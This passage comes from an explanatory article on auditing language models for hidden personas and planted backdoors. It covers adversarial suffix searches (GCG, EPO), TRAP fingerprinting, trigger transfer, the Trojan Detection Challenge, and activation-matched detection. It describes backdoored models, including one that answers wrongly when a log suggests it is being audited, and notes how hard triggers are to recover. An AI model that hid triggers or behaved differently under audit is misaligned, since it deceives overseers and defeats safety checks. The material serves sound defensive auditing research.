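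The method also detected text that ordinary questions did not elicit. The researchers trained the small model Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about made-up authors, then trained it to forget some of the answers. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but MiniPrompt could still compress a considerable share of them.

A similar test for a persona would need a different control, because short prompts commonly elicit personas. "Talk like a pirate" is a few tokens long and makes most chat models write in character for as long as the user likes. This shows that the models learned about pirates in pretraining, but it doesn't show that they are disposed to act like them.

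An auditor could instead test for an obscure character whose opinions and habits appear only in text that the developer may have used for training. The auditor would search for the shortest prompt that makes the model answer new questions as that character, excluding prompts with words that describe the character. A model trained on the text should need a shorter prompt than other models. Characters written after training would be the control, like the news sentences. A positive result would show that the model had learned the character, but not that the character would appear without a prompt.

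### Suffixes that identify a model

An auditor can learn something even from an arbitrary target by comparing how different models respond. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out whether an online service was secretly running a particular model. Asking the service wasn't reliable, because Mixtral-8x7B said it was BlenderBot 3.0 and a system prompt could make GPT-4 Turbo claim to be Claude.

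So they wrote a prompt asking for a random string of digits and used GCG to find a suffix that makes one model answer with a number chosen in advance, such as 4713. Other models should answer with some other number. The table shows the results for 100 suffixes optimized on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ten replies to each.

| Digits in the number | Llama-2-7B-Chat gives the number | Another model gives the number |
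|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |

With four digits and a prior of 10%, one correct answer would raise the probability that the service runs Llama-2-7B-Chat to about 98%, because that model gives the correct answer nearly 500 times as often as other models do. This estimate assumes that the service's other possible models behave like the ones Gubri and colleagues tested. In the earlier example with the strong search, a success barely changed the probability because the search worked almost as often on models without the persona.

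To keep the suffixes specific to one model, the researchers had to stop the search from writing the answer into the prompt. Ordinary GCG often included the number as digits, words or Roman numerals. Banning only digits wasn't enough, since one suffix optimized on Llama-2 included "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713. The researchers also banned 445 words related to numbers. In a comparison with four-digit targets, other models gave Llama-2's number 3.82% of the time without this ban and 0.13% with it. The researchers also ran the search for 1,500 steps, three times as many as Zou and colleagues, so that it would overfit to the chosen model.

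The suffixes worked at least 81% of the time at the usual sampling temperatures, but some changes to the system prompt made them fail. A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, because the service might be running the same model with a different system prompt.

TRAP identifies a set of weights but shows nothing about the model's character, since Llama-2 has no particular tendency to write 4713. To apply the comparison to personas, an auditor could run the same search on the suspect model and on similar models without the suspected training. A successful search on the suspect model wouldn't by itself be evidence about that training, but reaching a hostile persona much faster or more often than on the similar models would be.

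### Do suffixes carry over to other models?

TRAP relies on suffixes failing on other models, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported suffixes that worked on many. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Their paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first appeared in 2024 as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

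A later study optimized suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. The suffixes worked on some other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but had almost no effect on the six models trained for safety using preferences between replies. Suffixes also failed to transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat.

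When Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the same settings and scoring, they got similar results on the models both studies covered. They concluded that the disagreement came mainly from testing a wider range of models. Two other attack methods, including one that writes readable prompts, also transferred inconsistently.

An auditor can't conclude that a model is safe because suffixes that worked on other models fail on it. Even a search run on the model itself may find little. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimized this way raised the rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average, after up to 24 hours of search each. Models that developers had only fine-tuned on example replies were much easier to attack, but they refused a range of unsafe requests when asked normally, so a test with ordinary requests could have made them look as safe as models like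 Llama-2-13B-Chat.

Whether a suffix transfers between models also affects what an auditor can conclude from a forced persona. If one suffix makes many unrelated models act like a sailor, it probably contains a cue that any model would respond to, as the suffixes with trait names in the P4 study did. Such a result is weak evidence about any one model. A suffix that works on only one model depends on something specific to that model's weights, but this could as easily be a quirk in how the model processes odd text as a hidden sailor persona.

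### Recovering a planted trigger

A stricter test is to plant a behavior in a model and see whether a search finds the condition that triggers it. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge did this on a large scale. The organizers trained a model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Participants received all 100 targets, but the triggers for only 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

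The table shows results from *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) for the 1.4-billion-parameter version. Both scores measure overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, one between the model's output and the target, and the other between the planted triggers and the closest ones found.

| Method | Producing the target | Matching the planted triggers |
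|---|---|---|
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

With a better optimizer, the winning team could force nearly every target output, but its prompts were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. An auditor who saw only the forced outputs would know that the model could produce them, but not which inputs would trigger them in use.

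*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a later thesis (Maloyan, 2026), attributes this gap to the enormous number of possible triggers and recommends controlling the training data instead of relying on audits afterwards. But the number of triggers can't be the whole explanation. When participants started searches at a planted trigger, the searches often moved away from it because nearby prompts were even better at forcing the target output. The loss measures only how well a prompt produces the target, not whether it is the original trigger.

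An auditor may learn more from how quickly a search succeeds than from whether it succeeds. One team found a prompt for one target much faster when they started from the trigger for another, even when the two targets had nothing obvious in common. The team also suggested measuring how long a search takes from random starting points to judge how firmly a behavior had been planted. This measurement would be most informative when compared with the same search on a model without planted triggers.

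Deciding whether a model has a backdoor can be easier than finding the exact trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes methods that reconstruct possible triggers and use the results to tell backdoored models from clean ones. These methods reached acceptable performance in more than half of the program's test rounds, but they assume that the trigger is small and consistent, and they can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same output. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some harmless text looks more suspicious than a weakly planted trigger, so a method that catches most triggers also raises false alarms.

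In one of the simpler cases in *ContextBench*, the researchers trained Gemma-2-2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password, then searched for prompts that made wrong answers likely. GCG found the one-token password "flower" in 2.5% of cases, and EPO, which favors readable text, found it in 5.1%. Neither found the longer passwords "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The search changes one token at a time, and part of a password doesn't make wrong answers more likely.

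If each EPO attempt independently has a 5.1% chance of finding "flower", an auditor would need 58 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. Trying every token would be better. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so testing each one on a question takes about as many runs of the model as one standard GCG search. If none worked, the auditor could rule out any one-token password that affects that question. Testing every two-token password would take about 65 billion runs.

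The searches also failed on a broader trigger, in a model that answered wrongly whenever a system log suggested it was being audited. Many different texts could trigger the wrong answers, but each needed several words in combination, and neither method produced a prompt that resembled one. EPO did slightly better on a third model, which returned a hostile phrase when the prompt contained news from after its cutoff date. EPO found references to subjects such as the war in Ukraine, but its prompts averaged only 1.1 out of 10 for similarity to real recent headlines.

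Sometimes a search brought out the behavior without the trigger. In models trained to comply with harmful requests after a password, some prompts worked by switching to a different question or task. An auditor who didn't know the password could mistake such a prompt for it.

A better objective helped a lot. The researchers used examples of the audit trigger to train a simple classifier on the activations of the model with that trigger, then had EPO search along the classifier's direction. The resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. But an auditor who already has examples of the trigger has much less left to discover.

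### Finding text near a trigger

A method from September 2026 doesn't require the auditor to know the trigger or the behavior. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the suspect model with an imitation of it:

1. Take a public model that appears to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
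2. Give both models a wide range of other prompts and measure how much their activations differ.
3. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The ordinary prompts almost never include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the hidden behavior. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or something similar.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter in general differed by 6.1 standard deviations more than average, and the group about being obsessed with some other fictional franchise by 2.7. Together, these two groups pointed to both parts of the trigger, Harry Potter and obsession, even though neither group met the condition for the hidden behavior and the method didn't generate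 any replies.

A gradient search would have needed the Voldemort quotation as its target, and might have found an unrelated string that forced the model to produce it. The comparison instead suggests which circumstances matter, and that is closer to evidence of a disposition. The auditor still has to test prompts with those features.

The method ranked relevant prompts above chance for all eight backdoored models. It was much weaker on political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts was relevant. It also can't lead an auditor to an arbitrary password, because there is no related text to notice. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". The test also somewhat favored the method, because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, although the AI model that wrote the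 prompts didn't know about any backdoors.

### When one success is enough

Suppose a developer claims that no message can make its customer service agent delete a user's account without confirmation. If a search finds one message that does, the claim is false. The auditor can check this by sending the message again and seeing whether the agent deletes the account.

Such counterexamples matter for worst-case safety, which requires a system to behave acceptably on every input it could receive. An attacker will choose an input that works, even if ordinary users would almost never enter it. The user who lost the account is harmed either way, but the developer may need to know whether the suffix brought out a malicious character or exploited something like a software bug, because the two problems could need different repairs.

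An auditor needs to test a claim that a safe model could satisfy. "No input makes the model write 'I despise you all'" is false for almost any useful chat model, because a user can ask it to repeat the sentence. A more useful claim would either exclude prompts that contain or request the words, or be about an action that does harm however the user asks for it.

A failed search doesn't prove the developer's claim, and neither does retraining the model on a counterexample, since another message may still work. An auditor who finds nothing can make the result more informative by running the same search on copies of the model with planted failures of several kinds. Finding nothing in the original model means more if the search found 45 of 50 planted failures, and very little if it found only two.
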